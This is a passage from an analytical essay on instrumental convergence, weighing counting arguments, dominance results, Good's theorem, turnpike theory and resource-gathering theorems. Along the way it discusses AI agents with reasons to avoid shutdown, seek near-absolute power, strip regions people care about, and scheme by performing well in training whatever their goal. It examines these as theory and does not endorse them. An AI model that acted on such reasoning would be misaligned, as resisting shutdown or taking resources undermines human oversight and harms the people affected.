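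Their own example suggests that it isn't. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar point out that the training was compatible with two types of goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end.

By their definition, though, the agent's training was compatible with many more goals. The definition lets each state have its own reward, so the set also includes goals that reward standing on some arbitrary ledge halfway through a new level. If training drew uniformly from the set, the result would nearly always be a goal like this, and the agent would head for a place of no significance. Instead, the agent kept doing what had worked before. The goal it learned was wrong, but it was simple and recognisable,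 and it carried over from old states to new ones.

In later comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Zack Davis adds that researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels. Astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin.

### What would make a count legitimate

Belrose and Pope trace the problem to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often, but it works only when applied to the faces. If we applied it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect the die to land on its corners.

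A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong makes the same point with a puzzle about circles. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is one third if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random. It is one half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made, and the post argues that the same is true of random goals.

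One reader replied that under almost any sensible way of describing the possible minds, friendly ones would make up a tiny share unless somebody wrote friendliness into the description. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced plenty of clever animals with legs. The author still thinks that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

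Evan Hubinger, who has defended a counting argument for deceptive systems, agrees that counting functions is never sound and would instead count the programs or parameter settings that implement them. A simple rule, such as a straight line through some data points, has a huge number of implementations, because once a program specifies the rule, the rest of its code can be anything. This kind of count correctly predicts that networks will often generalise. But nobody in the exchange had carried it out for goals in a realistic network, and Hubinger acknowledged that drawing conclusions about deception from such low-level facts is hard.

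Davis asks what counting adds once we weight each possibility by its simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but the guess that it is close to 0.6 is very safe. Steven Byrnes replies that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, since a short specification leaves more of the program free to vary. Byrnes also thinks that the evidence from simple networks misses something important about capable ones. A system able to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so good performance would not rule out any goals.

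This argument is probably the best reason to doubt that success with addition and CoinRun will carry over. It makes the set of compatible goals very large, but it doesn't show which of them training will produce. It also assumes a system that already plans well enough to see why it should behave for now, and how that system got its goal before then is again a question about training.

### Prediction without a default

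Without some account of how training determines goals, the developer has no default probability for whether the system will seek power. Thorstad concludes more generally that such predictions need substantive assumptions about what the agent is like and how it learned. These assumptions help us predict a particular system, but Tarsney warns that a result that depends on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals gives only limited support to the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals.

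None of this affects what it is rational to do given a particular goal. If training gave an agent the values (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), it should go right and has a reason to avoid being shut down on the way, however unlikely those values were. We can sometimes tell that an agent has such a reason without knowing which goal it got from training. If a planner in CoinRun wants only the coin or only to reach the end of the level, being switched off halfway would stop it from getting what it wants in either case.

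## Choices that are better for every goal

The CoinRun planner is a small example of dominance. One choice dominates another for a class of goals if it is at least as good for every goal in the class. Here, staying on is better for both goals.

A class of two goals isn't very interesting, but if some choice were better than its alternatives for every plausible goal, it would no longer matter which goal training produced.

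The obvious candidate is having more options. Suppose S is a set of options, and T contains everything in S and perhaps more. Then for any utility function u,

(highest u available in T) ≥ (highest u available in S)

because the best option in S is also in T. That is the whole proof. It works for chess, diamonds, human welfare and the agent's own destruction. It doesn't follow that the extra options are worth anything. If the diamond maker gets permission to open a bakery, the largest number of diamonds it can make probably stays the same.

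Economists have studied the same idea in preferences. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later, and who regard any set as at least as good as each of its subsets. Such people may strictly prefer two sets combined to either set alone. This would be odd if they already knew what they wanted, because the best option in the combined set must come from one of the two. Kreps proves that they behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. Someone equally likely to want tea or coffee tomorrow has an even chance of being satisfied by a cupboard with only one of them and is sure to be satisfied by a cupboard with both. The average over possible wants here describes the agent's own uncertainty, not an outside observer's guess about which goal the agent has.

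The proof that more options can't hurt depends on three conditions. First, the extra options must bring no burdens of their own, and in practice they often do. Gallow points out that more options take more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer fewer, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment. Second, the agent must reliably maximise expected utility, now and later, by its current standards. Someone trying to give up smoking, for example, may reasonably prefer a house with no cigarettes. Third, the extra option must not change how anyone else behaves. A seller who can't lower the price may do better than one who can, because buyers then have no reason to haggle.

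These conditions exclude many real situations, but none of them is about how common any goal is.

### More lotteries, and room in every direction

Tarsney bases a theory of power on this fact. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and ends at one of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach, possibly by tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery over the final outcomes, so we can describe a position in the tree by the set of lotteries available from it. The agent's utility function covers only final outcomes, with no rewards along the way and no discount factor, unlike in the theorem by Turner and colleagues.

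The simplest notion of power in this model is inclusion. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. So more power is never worse, whatever the agent's utility function.

Tarsney's first proposition is that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose the position with more power than the one with less. Because agents can mix strategies by tossing coins, the set of lotteries available from each position has no dents or holes, so a flat boundary can separate it from any lottery outside it. For any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function therefore ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. If every such neighbourhood of utility functions has a nonzero probability, there is some chance that the agent strictly prefers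 the larger set. No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, and indifferent agents choose at random, so the larger set is the more likely choice.

"Never worse" is true of each goal separately, but "more likely" requires a probability distribution over goals, which brings back some of the counting. If we know only that a particular agent can have more power in the sense of inclusion, we can conclude that it wouldn't lose by taking that power, but not that it has any reason to take it.

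A stricter notion of power, which Tarsney calls interiority, fixes this by requiring the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z. In a weak position, each happens with probability 1/3 whatever the agent does. In a strong position, the agent can move up to 1/6 of the probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that wants X and dislikes Z can then raise X's probability to 1/2 by lowering Z's to 1/6. An agent with the opposite preferences can do the reverse.

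| Utilities of X, Y, Z | Expected utility in the weak position | Expected utility in the strong position |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The strong position is better by 1/6 in every row except the last, where the agent doesn't care what happens.

The general proof uses the same idea. In the stronger position, the agent can choose the best lottery available in the weaker position, as well as every lottery close to it. It can therefore move a small amount of probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and the result is strictly better than anything available in the weaker position. This fails only for agents that are indifferent among all outcomes, which Tarsney sets aside because they have, in effect, no final goals.

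This is his second proposition, and its proof doesn't depend on counting goals. He states it for a randomly generated agent, which chooses the stronger position with probability 1, but the proof works for each utility function separately. The result would therefore hold even if training strongly favoured some goals over others.

The result also depends on planning in a way that the Pac-Man count did not. Turner and Tadepalli found that even an agent that picks an ending at random mostly avoids the ghost. In the example with X, Y and Z, the strong position helps only an agent that can tell which outcomes to make more likely. An agent that moved probability around at random would on average do no better there than in the weak position.

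### Survival and resources

Tarsney suggests that several items on the usual list of instrumental goals are special cases of these two notions of power. Survival is probably the clearest example. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever will happen without it. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival is at least as good as destruction for every goal. If the surviving agent can also push events a little in every direction, survival is strictly better for every agent that isn't indifferent.

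The argument fails for the robot whose reward is in Off, which goes straight to the switch. Doing nothing while switched on is not the same outcome as being off, because with each step the robot idles in On, it loses a step it could have spent in Off. Survival therefore doesn't include everything that shutdown offers, so dominance doesn't apply.

Gallow's framework makes this problem general. He distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which two acts might lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which the description of an outcome includes what the agent did to get there. In a grand-world decision, no two acts can lead to the same outcome, so the lotteries that follow one act can never include those that follow another. Gallow proves that each act available in such a decision is uniquely best for infinitely many desires, so no act is best for every possible desire. He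 thinks we should describe real agents' decisions this way, because a real agent might care about what it does as well as what results.

I think the most important limit on dominance is that the results hold only for goals about outcomes, where an outcome doesn't include how the agent got there or whether it is still running. That is a substantial assumption about a system's goal, but not about how many possible goals are of this kind. If a system that manages medicines for hospitals cares only about whether the hospitals get them, the argument applies to it, however unusual that goal may be. We would still have to find out whether that is what the system cares about.

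Resources fit the pattern less neatly. Tarsney says that it involves "quite a bit of idealization" to treat money, energy and computing power as expanding an agent's options in every direction, since this assumes that the resource helps with any end at all. An agent that cares only about whether it rains next Tuesday has little use for a million dollars. If it can leave the money unspent, having it does the agent no harm and no good.

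Gathering resources must also have no downside, but it usually takes time. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources would only delay the milk. For longer projects, whether the delay is worth it depends on how resources grow, which we can't settle by dominance.

### Free information

There is a well-known theorem about information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility should never turn down free evidence before making a decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, in Savage's work on decision theory, and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

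One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which is possible only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 in fine weather and −6 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and fine weather and rain are equally likely. With no further information, the photographer should go, because the expected value of going is 2. Now suppose a perfect forecast is available for free. The photographer goes if the forecast is for fine weather and stays at home if it is for rain. This yields 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so the expected value rises to 5.

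The general proof compares two quantities. Without the evidence, the agent has to choose one act for every possible observation, so it gets

maximum over acts of (average over observations of the act's value)

With the evidence, it can choose a different act for each observation, so it gets

average over observations of (maximum over acts of the act's value)

The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz identifies this inequality as the core of the proof. The two are equal if the same act is best whatever the agent observes. For example, the forecast has no value if the photographer would enjoy the trip even in the rain.

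Tarsney points out that this is closely related to inclusion. Before the forecast, the photographer could go or stay at home. Both strategies are still available after it, because the photographer can ignore the forecast. The photographer can now also go only if the forecast is for fine weather, or go only if it is for rain. The last strategy is foolish, but the photographer doesn't have to use it.

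Good's theorem therefore has conditions much like those for extra options, and philosophers have found cases that don't meet them. Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the novel's villain is. The information is free, but it is rational to refuse it because it would spoil the novel. In terms of inclusion, learning the villain's name removes the option of reading the novel in suspense.

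Gallow describes a stranger case in which Sia, his imaginary superintelligent agent, wants only paperclips but gives some up to avoid learning a prediction. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that Sia would hand one over today, and none otherwise. Before deciding whether to hand one over, Sia can learn the prediction for free or give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it. Suppose Sia follows evidential decision theory and always picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen.

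If Sia learns the prediction, handing over a paperclip is a pure loss, so it won't do it. The predictor will have foreseen this, so Sia ends up with nothing. If Sia instead gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, handing one over is evidence that it received the 100, so it hands one over and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. Staying ignorant is therefore the better choice. If Sia could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip, it could accept the free information and keep 99.

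Good's theorem also requires precise probabilities. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such agents.

The cases with predictors and spoiled novels are fairly unusual, and in ordinary decisions, relevant information that is easy to get is usually worth having. But these cases show that "every goal" always means every goal of an agent that chooses in a certain way, in a certain kind of situation.

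### When an agent has to trade some options for others

In practice, agents rarely get to add options without losing any. Someone who becomes a surgeon can do many things that other people can't, but probably can't also become a concert pianist. Neither inclusion nor interiority can rank these two careers, because each career makes some lotteries available that the other doesn't. Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely, if ever, fit either notion exactly. He thinks both notions may still be useful approximations, as Good's theorem is useful even though information is almost never literally free.

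To cover more cases, he ignores which outcomes the agent can affect and considers only how much it can affect them. In this sense, one position has at least as much power as another if its lotteries include a reshuffled copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues use the same method for visit distributions, and it has the same drawback.

Suppose an agent can go up or down. Going up gives X, Y and Z the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power, since it offers a copy of that lottery and one more. But Z has probability 1/6 in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X.

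If reshuffled utility functions are equally likely, the agent is equally likely to choose either position, and the extra power makes no difference. Tarsney's third proposition is therefore only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power, in this reshuffled sense, as the one with less.

His fourth proposition gets a stronger result by requiring room in every direction around the reshuffled copy. A random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the position with more power. The proof uses utility functions for which the weaker position and its reshuffled copy are about equally good. For these, the extra room around the copy makes the stronger position better. This is still only a tendency. Suppose one position gives X a probability of 0.8, and another gives Y a probability of about 0.8 with a little room to adjust all three probabilities. The second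 position has more power, but an agent that wants only X should choose the first.

So we have to count goals again as soon as the agent has to give something up. For a trained system, both of these propositions are again open to the critics' objection.

### Why there is no complete ranking by power

Tarsney's fifth proposition rules out any definition of power that ranks every pair of positions, at least if agents with unknown goals are supposed to favour whichever position ranks higher.

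In his proof, the agent can either remove any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely, or make any one outcome more likely. With three outcomes, removing one leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Making one more likely gives it a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each.

| Utilities | Remove the worst outcome | Boost the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
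| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that assigns utilities 0, 1 and 1 to three outcomes wants the power to prevent the first, since that is the only bad one. If the utilities are 1, 0 and 0 instead, the agent wants the power to make the first outcome more likely, because no other outcome is good.

Reshuffling doesn't help here, because it turns each agent into another that is just as easy or hard to please. We could be completely impartial among the outcomes and still be nearly certain that the agent will choose to remove one, or that it will choose to boost one. So whichever position we ranked first, there would be an impartial distribution of goals under which most agents chose the other.

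We can see this with one of the measures that Tarsney considers, which is the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. With three outcomes there are eight sets, including the empty one, and the averages are about 0.69 for removing and 0.65 for boosting. Removing gives more power by this measure, but the hard-to-please agent still prefers boosting.

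A more specific assumption about goals would determine how likely the agent is to choose removing over boosting. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1 and the other has utility m, then removing is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting is worth (3 + m)/5, so removing is better whenever m is more than 1/3. If the three utilities are independent random numbers, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the agent removes an outcome with probability 2/3. This probability comes from the assumption about how goals arise, not from anything about power or planning.

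### Absolute power

This problem doesn't apply to positions of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can produce every lottery, including all those available from removing an outcome or boosting one. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents can both get an expected utility of 1, so neither can do better in any other position. This is plain dominance and involves no reshuffling.

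No agent is likely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in probabilities change expected utility only slightly. Suppose an agent can give any outcome it chooses a probability of 99%, with the other two splitting the remaining 1% equally. The hard-to-please agent gets 0.99, compared with 0.6 from boosting. The easy-to-please agent gets 0.995, which is more than the 0.8 from boosting but slightly less than the 1 from removing its worst outcome. So an agent that already has almost everything it wants may not benefit from even this much power.

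Agents also differ in how much risk they should accept. Suppose an attempt at absolute power either succeeds or produces the agent's worst outcome. A hard-to-please agent that could otherwise boost its favourite outcome should accept any risk of failure below 40%. An easy-to-please agent that could otherwise remove its worst outcome shouldn't accept any risk.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. It may not help much in predicting what future AI systems will do if their world is like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power. In such a world, seeking power is usually risky, and it closes off some desirable options, such as a quiet private life.

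The last example also shows that whether a choice dominates depends on how outcomes are described. If "a quiet life in which I never took control" counts as an outcome, an agent that has taken control can't bring it about, however powerful it has become. So absolute power dominates only for goals that don't depend on how the agent got it.

### Is the result trivial?

Gallow argues that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then it is useful to have. But free birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena at no cost are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligence will lead to robots that wield birthday candles and dance the Macarena.

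Tarsney replies that his definitions don't refer to the agent's own ends, and that his results, though elementary, have consequences for what agents will give up. An agent that strictly prefers a stronger position will give something up or run some risk to reach it. In the earlier example, the strong position lets the agent move 1/6 of the probability between outcomes. Suppose the agent can stay in the weak position or gamble on reaching the strong one, with a probability p of getting its worst outcome instead. An agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 should gamble if (1 − p) × 1/2 is more than 1/3, so p must be below 1/3. For an agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0, the limit is 1/5. Every other agent that isn't indifferent has a limit between these, so all of them should accept any risk below one in five, whichever outcomes they prefer.

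I think this answers the objection of triviality. A free birthday candle adds an option, but an agent with no use for candles won't run any risk to get one, whereas every agent that cares about the outcome would run some risk to get room in every direction.

However, that risk depends on how much the stronger position adds. If it let the agent move only 1/100 of the probability instead of 1/6, the risk that every agent would accept would fall to about 1.5%. The agent also has to weigh the downsides of pursuing that position. Gallow isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Some people have told him that the downsides would be much smaller for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so their claim assumes something about its desires.

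He is right about drawbacks such as boredom or distaste. But the chance of failure is also a drawback, and it probably falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever its goal.

None of this shows how much power an agent would seek. As Thorstad points out, most people want some money, but very few want to control humanity. This is partly because they expect to fail, but most people also find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

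## Why long plans favour gathering resources first

Dominance does not determine whether an agent should gather resources before working towards its goal. That depends on how much the resources return and how long the agent has to use them.

### An investment with a threshold

Suppose an agent can spend 10 units of some general-purpose resource, such as money or electricity, on a machine that returns 1 unit in each later step. Suppose also that every unit the agent uses is worth the same amount, v, to its goal. If the agent doesn't discount the future, investing costs it 10v and brings in v for each step that remains, so the machine pays only if more than 10 steps remain. Over an endless horizon with a discount factor γ, it pays if

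v(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) > 10v

The sum in brackets is γ/(1 − γ), so the machine is worthwhile if γ is more than 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent that discounts and has a deadline needs more time than one that only has a deadline. At γ = 0.95, the machine is worthwhile only if at least 15 steps remain.

The value v appears on both sides and cancels, so the threshold is the same for a chess player who gets one game out of each unit and a diamond maker who gets three diamonds. It would also be the same for a goal that no other agent has ever had. A longer horizon changes which choice is better here, unlike in the case of the robot that could be On or Off, and the change is in the same direction for every goal that can use the units.

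The effect is much larger if the agent can reinvest. Suppose the agent starts with one machine, and in each step a machine can either build a copy of itself or do one unit of work for the goal.

| Steps available | Work done if it starts work at once | Work done if it copies until the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 20 | 524,288 |

If their plans have ten steps, the chess player and the diamond maker can take the same first nine and differ only in the last.

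If there is no last step and γ is above 1/2, the agent in this example never makes a diamond, because another round of copying is always better than starting work. Real growth eventually slows down, and at that point the agent should start working on its goal. The length of this shared first stage therefore depends on how long the resources keep growing as well as how far ahead the agent looks.

### Turnpikes

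Assuming that machines can do any kind of work is a simplification. A real economy has many kinds of equipment, and the chess player wants to end up with processors while the diamond maker wants presses. Economists have studied whether these planners would still begin the same way.

John von Neumann described an economy in which goods produce more goods, and proved that under certain conditions there is a mix of goods that can keep growing in fixed proportions at the highest possible rate. In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that a planner who wants a quite different mix at the end should still spend most of a long plan close to the fastest-growing one. They called this fastest-growing path the turnpike, after American toll roads, because a driver with a long way to go does best to join the fast road, even if it is a detour, and leave it near the destination.

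Suppose the fastest-growing mix consists of robots and generators and grows by 10% per period, while any very different mix, such as one with a lot of presses, grows by at most 5%. The diamond maker can build up robots and generators first and convert them to presses at the end, but the conversion loses half their value. This isn't worth it for a short plan, but it is from 15 periods onwards, because 1.1¹⁵/2 is slightly more than 1.05¹⁵.

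We can use the same numbers to see why the best plan never strays from the turnpike for long. If a plan lasts T periods and spends τ of them far from the fastest-growing mix, it multiplies the value of the agent's stock by at most

1.1^(T − τ) × 1.05^τ

Staying on the turnpike for all T periods and then converting multiplies the starting resources by (1.1^T)/2. A plan that strays for τ periods can match this only if (1.05/1.1)^τ is at least 1/2, so τ can't be more than 14. T cancels, so the limit is 14 periods whether the plan lasts 50 periods or 5,000. The limit is also 14 for the chess player, as long as converting to processors loses no more than half. An agent that loses more in conversion can stray for longer, but its limit doesn't depend on the plan's length either.

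*Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (Radner 1973, first published in 1961) proved a general theorem of this kind for a planner who cares only about the final state. Every best path stays close to the path of balanced growth in all but a limited number of periods, and that limit doesn't depend on the length of the path. The proof gives each good a price, chosen so that no process can increase the total value faster than balanced growth does, and adds up the value that a path loses when it is away from balanced growth. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie 1976) used this method for economies that change over time and may have no best path of balanced growth.

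*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cites McKenzie's article as an earlier study of how certain paths tend to be optimal. The two are similar, but Turner and colleagues compare how many reward functions favour each move, whereas a turnpike theorem applies to each final valuation separately. The theorem would therefore hold for the diamond maker even if it covered no other possible agent's goal.

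### Which conditions an AI agent might not meet

One of the two conditions Radner considers most restrictive is that a single mix of stocks in the economy grows faster than any other. If two mixes tied for fastest, two planners might choose different ones, but both would still build up their stocks, so this condition matters little for whether agents gather resources.

The other condition is more doubtful for an AI agent. The planner's preferences over final states must be homogeneous, meaning roughly that multiplying two final stocks by the same factor never changes which one is better. A planner that always wants more presses meets this condition, but one that has no use for more than 1,000 doesn't. It prefers 1,000 presses to 500, but if both stocks are doubled, it is indifferent between 2,000 and 1,000. Many of the tasks people give AI systems have a fixed target like this.

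Assuming that an agent cares only about the final state is also a substantial restriction. A system that has to supply hospitals every week can't spend ten years building warehouses first. Turnpike theorems also exist for agents that value what happens along the way, but the path these agents take depends on what they value.

Piunovskiy (2021) makes this precise for Markov decision processes in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*. The agent collects rewards for a set number of steps and then a terminal reward that depends on where it ends up. If each state has only one best action over an infinite horizon, a long enough plan begins with those actions whatever the terminal reward is. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a chessboard and a bonus for finishing in a particular room. If the plan is long enough, the robot plays chess for most of the time and sets off for the room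 near the end, so moving the bonus to another room doesn't affect how it begins. Its first actions still depend on the per-step rewards, so if it got 1 for each step at an easel instead, it would begin by painting.

The terminal reward can also matter however long the plan is. Suppose the robot starts in front of two doors that lock behind it, and the rooms beyond them give the same reward per step. Both doors are optimal over an endless horizon, but over any finite one, a bonus for finishing in one of the rooms determines which door the robot chooses. When the agent doesn't discount the future, Piunovskiy needs a further condition. It holds if, for example, there is a state that the agent has some chance of being in after a certain number of steps, wherever it starts and whatever it does. A world with two separate dead ends has no such state. So agents with different goals may agree about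 what to build while they can still convert it, but they may disagree about steps they can't undo.

The classical growth models also assume that doubling every input doubles the output, nothing is uncertain, and there is only one planner. An AI agent would run out of cheap sites, have breakdowns, and share the world with people and other systems with their own plans. They might also interrupt it, which matters more the longer its plan is. Economists and mathematicians have relaxed some of these assumptions. For example, *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) extends the theory to settings with several players. But each extension has its own conditions, and it isn't obvious that an AI agent among people would meet them.

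More importantly, an economy on the turnpike grows by producing things, so the theorems give a planner a reason to build generators but not to take anyone else's.

### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a different model, which deals directly with taking resources. The universe is divided into regions, each with its own state, and the agent has a pool of resources. In each step, the agent allocates some of its resources to the regions and chooses an action for each region. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there. Actions can change the region's state and can use up or produce resources. Resources here include technology and whatever the agent needs to travel to a distant region.

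The agent decides when to stop. Only the final state matters, and its value is the sum of the values of the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The model has no discounting and no deadline, so the agent can take as long as it likes over an investment. It therefore assumes the long horizon that the machine costing 10 units needed.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it uses and at some point produces something extra. A cheap lunch is a "free lunch" if the agent can carry it out without starting with any resources. They give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since panels take energy to make and later give it back. But their formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if we treat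 building them and recovering the energy as one long step.

They prove three theorems:

- Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy that leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch there. Some optimal strategy then gathers resources from the region. This is dominance again, since adding the lunch does the agent no harm.
- Theorem 2 adds that the region's resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal strategy then gathers resources from the region.
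- Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

Suppose an agent wants telescopes. It can build 100 without touching a certain desert, or 130 if it covers the desert with solar panels. If the agent is indifferent to the desert, Theorem 2 applies and every optimal strategy uses the desert. Now suppose the agent likes the desert, and the difference between the desert's best and worst states is worth 20 telescopes to it. Using the desert gains the agent 30 telescopes and loses it at most the equivalent of 20, so it still uses the desert. If the panels allowed only 10 extra telescopes, Theorem 3 wouldn't apply, and the agent might leave the desert alone or look for a less damaging way to use it.

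Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that the agent does something in the region that produces new resources. A single panel in a corner of the desert would satisfy both theorems.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a much more drastic result in an example they call the Bit Universe. Every region contains m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. In each step and each region, the agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

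Suppose there are three regions of four bits each, and the agent is indifferent to one of them, called h. The other two regions matter equally to it and together contain six 0s and two 1s. Without touching h, the best it can do is burn three of the 0s and use the energy to turn the other three into 1s, which gives it five 1s. If it burns all four bits in h, it can turn four 0s into 1s, then burn one of the two remaining 0s to convert the other, which gives it seven 1s.

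In general, if there are at least m 0s outside h, every optimal strategy burns all of the bits in h or all but one. Suppose two bits in h are still unburned at the end. If a 0 remains outside h, the agent could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned some bit outside h, because the bits it burned in h didn't supply enough energy to convert all the 0s. It could have spared that outside bit by burning one of the two bits in h instead, and used the energy from the other to make sure the spared bit is a 1. In both cases the agent could have done better, so its strategy wasn't optimal.

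Caring about h doesn't lead the agent to leave it alone. An agent that gives h any positive weight never leaves two 0s there, since it could burn one and convert the other. It may keep many 1s in h or burn them for use elsewhere, depending on the weights. Inhabitants of h who liked 0s would be unhappy in either case.

### The assumption about what the agent cares about

These results do not depend on counting goals, because each holds for any utility function that meets its conditions, however rare that function is. But one condition for stripping a region is that the agent is indifferent to it or cares about it fairly weakly. This is an assumption about the agent's goal, and it does not follow from planning.

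Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results for indifferent agents unsurprising. Thorstad cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, and we already knew that an agent that cared as little about people would not treat them well. The interesting case is an agent that does care about people. Thorstad points out that something has to set the weight on the region where people live. Designers would naturally make this weight large, and the agent would then bring resources into that region from the others.

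This is a good objection to treating the Bit Universe as a prediction, although a large weight protects only what the agent values in the region. If the designers gave h a high weight but mistakenly made the agent prefer 1s there, filling h with 1s would be a high priority for the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect such a mismatch because human preferences are complicated and, they think, independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that their theorems do not establish this independence. Whether a trained system's preferences are independent of ours depends on its training.

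Whether the agent should spare the desert also depends on the horizon. Suppose using the desert gives the agent one extra telescope in every step, and ruining it is a single loss worth 20 telescopes. An agent with 15 steps left should spare the desert, and one with 25 should ruin it. But if the ruined desert bothers the agent in every step, by the equivalent of two telescopes, ruining it is never worthwhile, however long the horizon. The benefits of a long plan can outweigh a one-off loss, but not a loss that recurs with the benefit and is larger each time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent can't have such a recurring concern, because its utility depends only on the final state. Thorstad's version of the model allows one, because it adds up utility over all the steps.

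The utility function also can't represent an agent that cares how it got its resources, or one that would accept some damage to either of two regions but not to both, because it only adds up the final states of separate regions. Thorstad mentions several familiar ways of resisting such trade-offs, including moral constraints, risk aversion and a limit on how much utility any outcome can have.

### Goals that need little

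The simplest limit on gathering resources is having enough. Suppose an agent has 20 units and needs 8 to finish its task. The machine that takes 10 units to acquire would still return them after 10 steps, but the agent doesn't need the extra units, however far ahead it looks. If the task needs 30 units and isn't urgent, the agent should invest until it has 30 and then stop.

The Bit Universe has the same limit, which is why the result needs at least m 0s outside h. If there were only two 0s elsewhere, the agent would need two units of energy and could leave two of the four bits in h alone. It would have no reason to burn those two, but since it is indifferent to h, it would have no reason to spare them either, so a very small consideration could decide whether it burns them.

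Uncertainty is often a reason to gather resources first. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers. A single proof would fully satisfy that goal, but a system that doesn't know how much computing it will need could benefit from having more. Spare parts and backup power likewise make success more likely in a modest task that might go wrong.

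How much an agent should gather depends on the downsides of gathering. Suppose an agent's task has an 8% chance of failure and each extra batch of resources halves that chance. The first batch reduces it by 4 percentage points and the next by 2. If gathering a batch carries a risk of about 0.1% of ruining the whole task, the agent should gather six batches, because the sixth still reduces the chance of failure by 0.125 points but a seventh would reduce it by only about 0.06. If gathering had no downsides, the agent would never have a reason to stop. An agent with a satiable goal therefore still has an incentive to gather resources, but the benefit shrinks so quickly that small downsides are enough to stop it.

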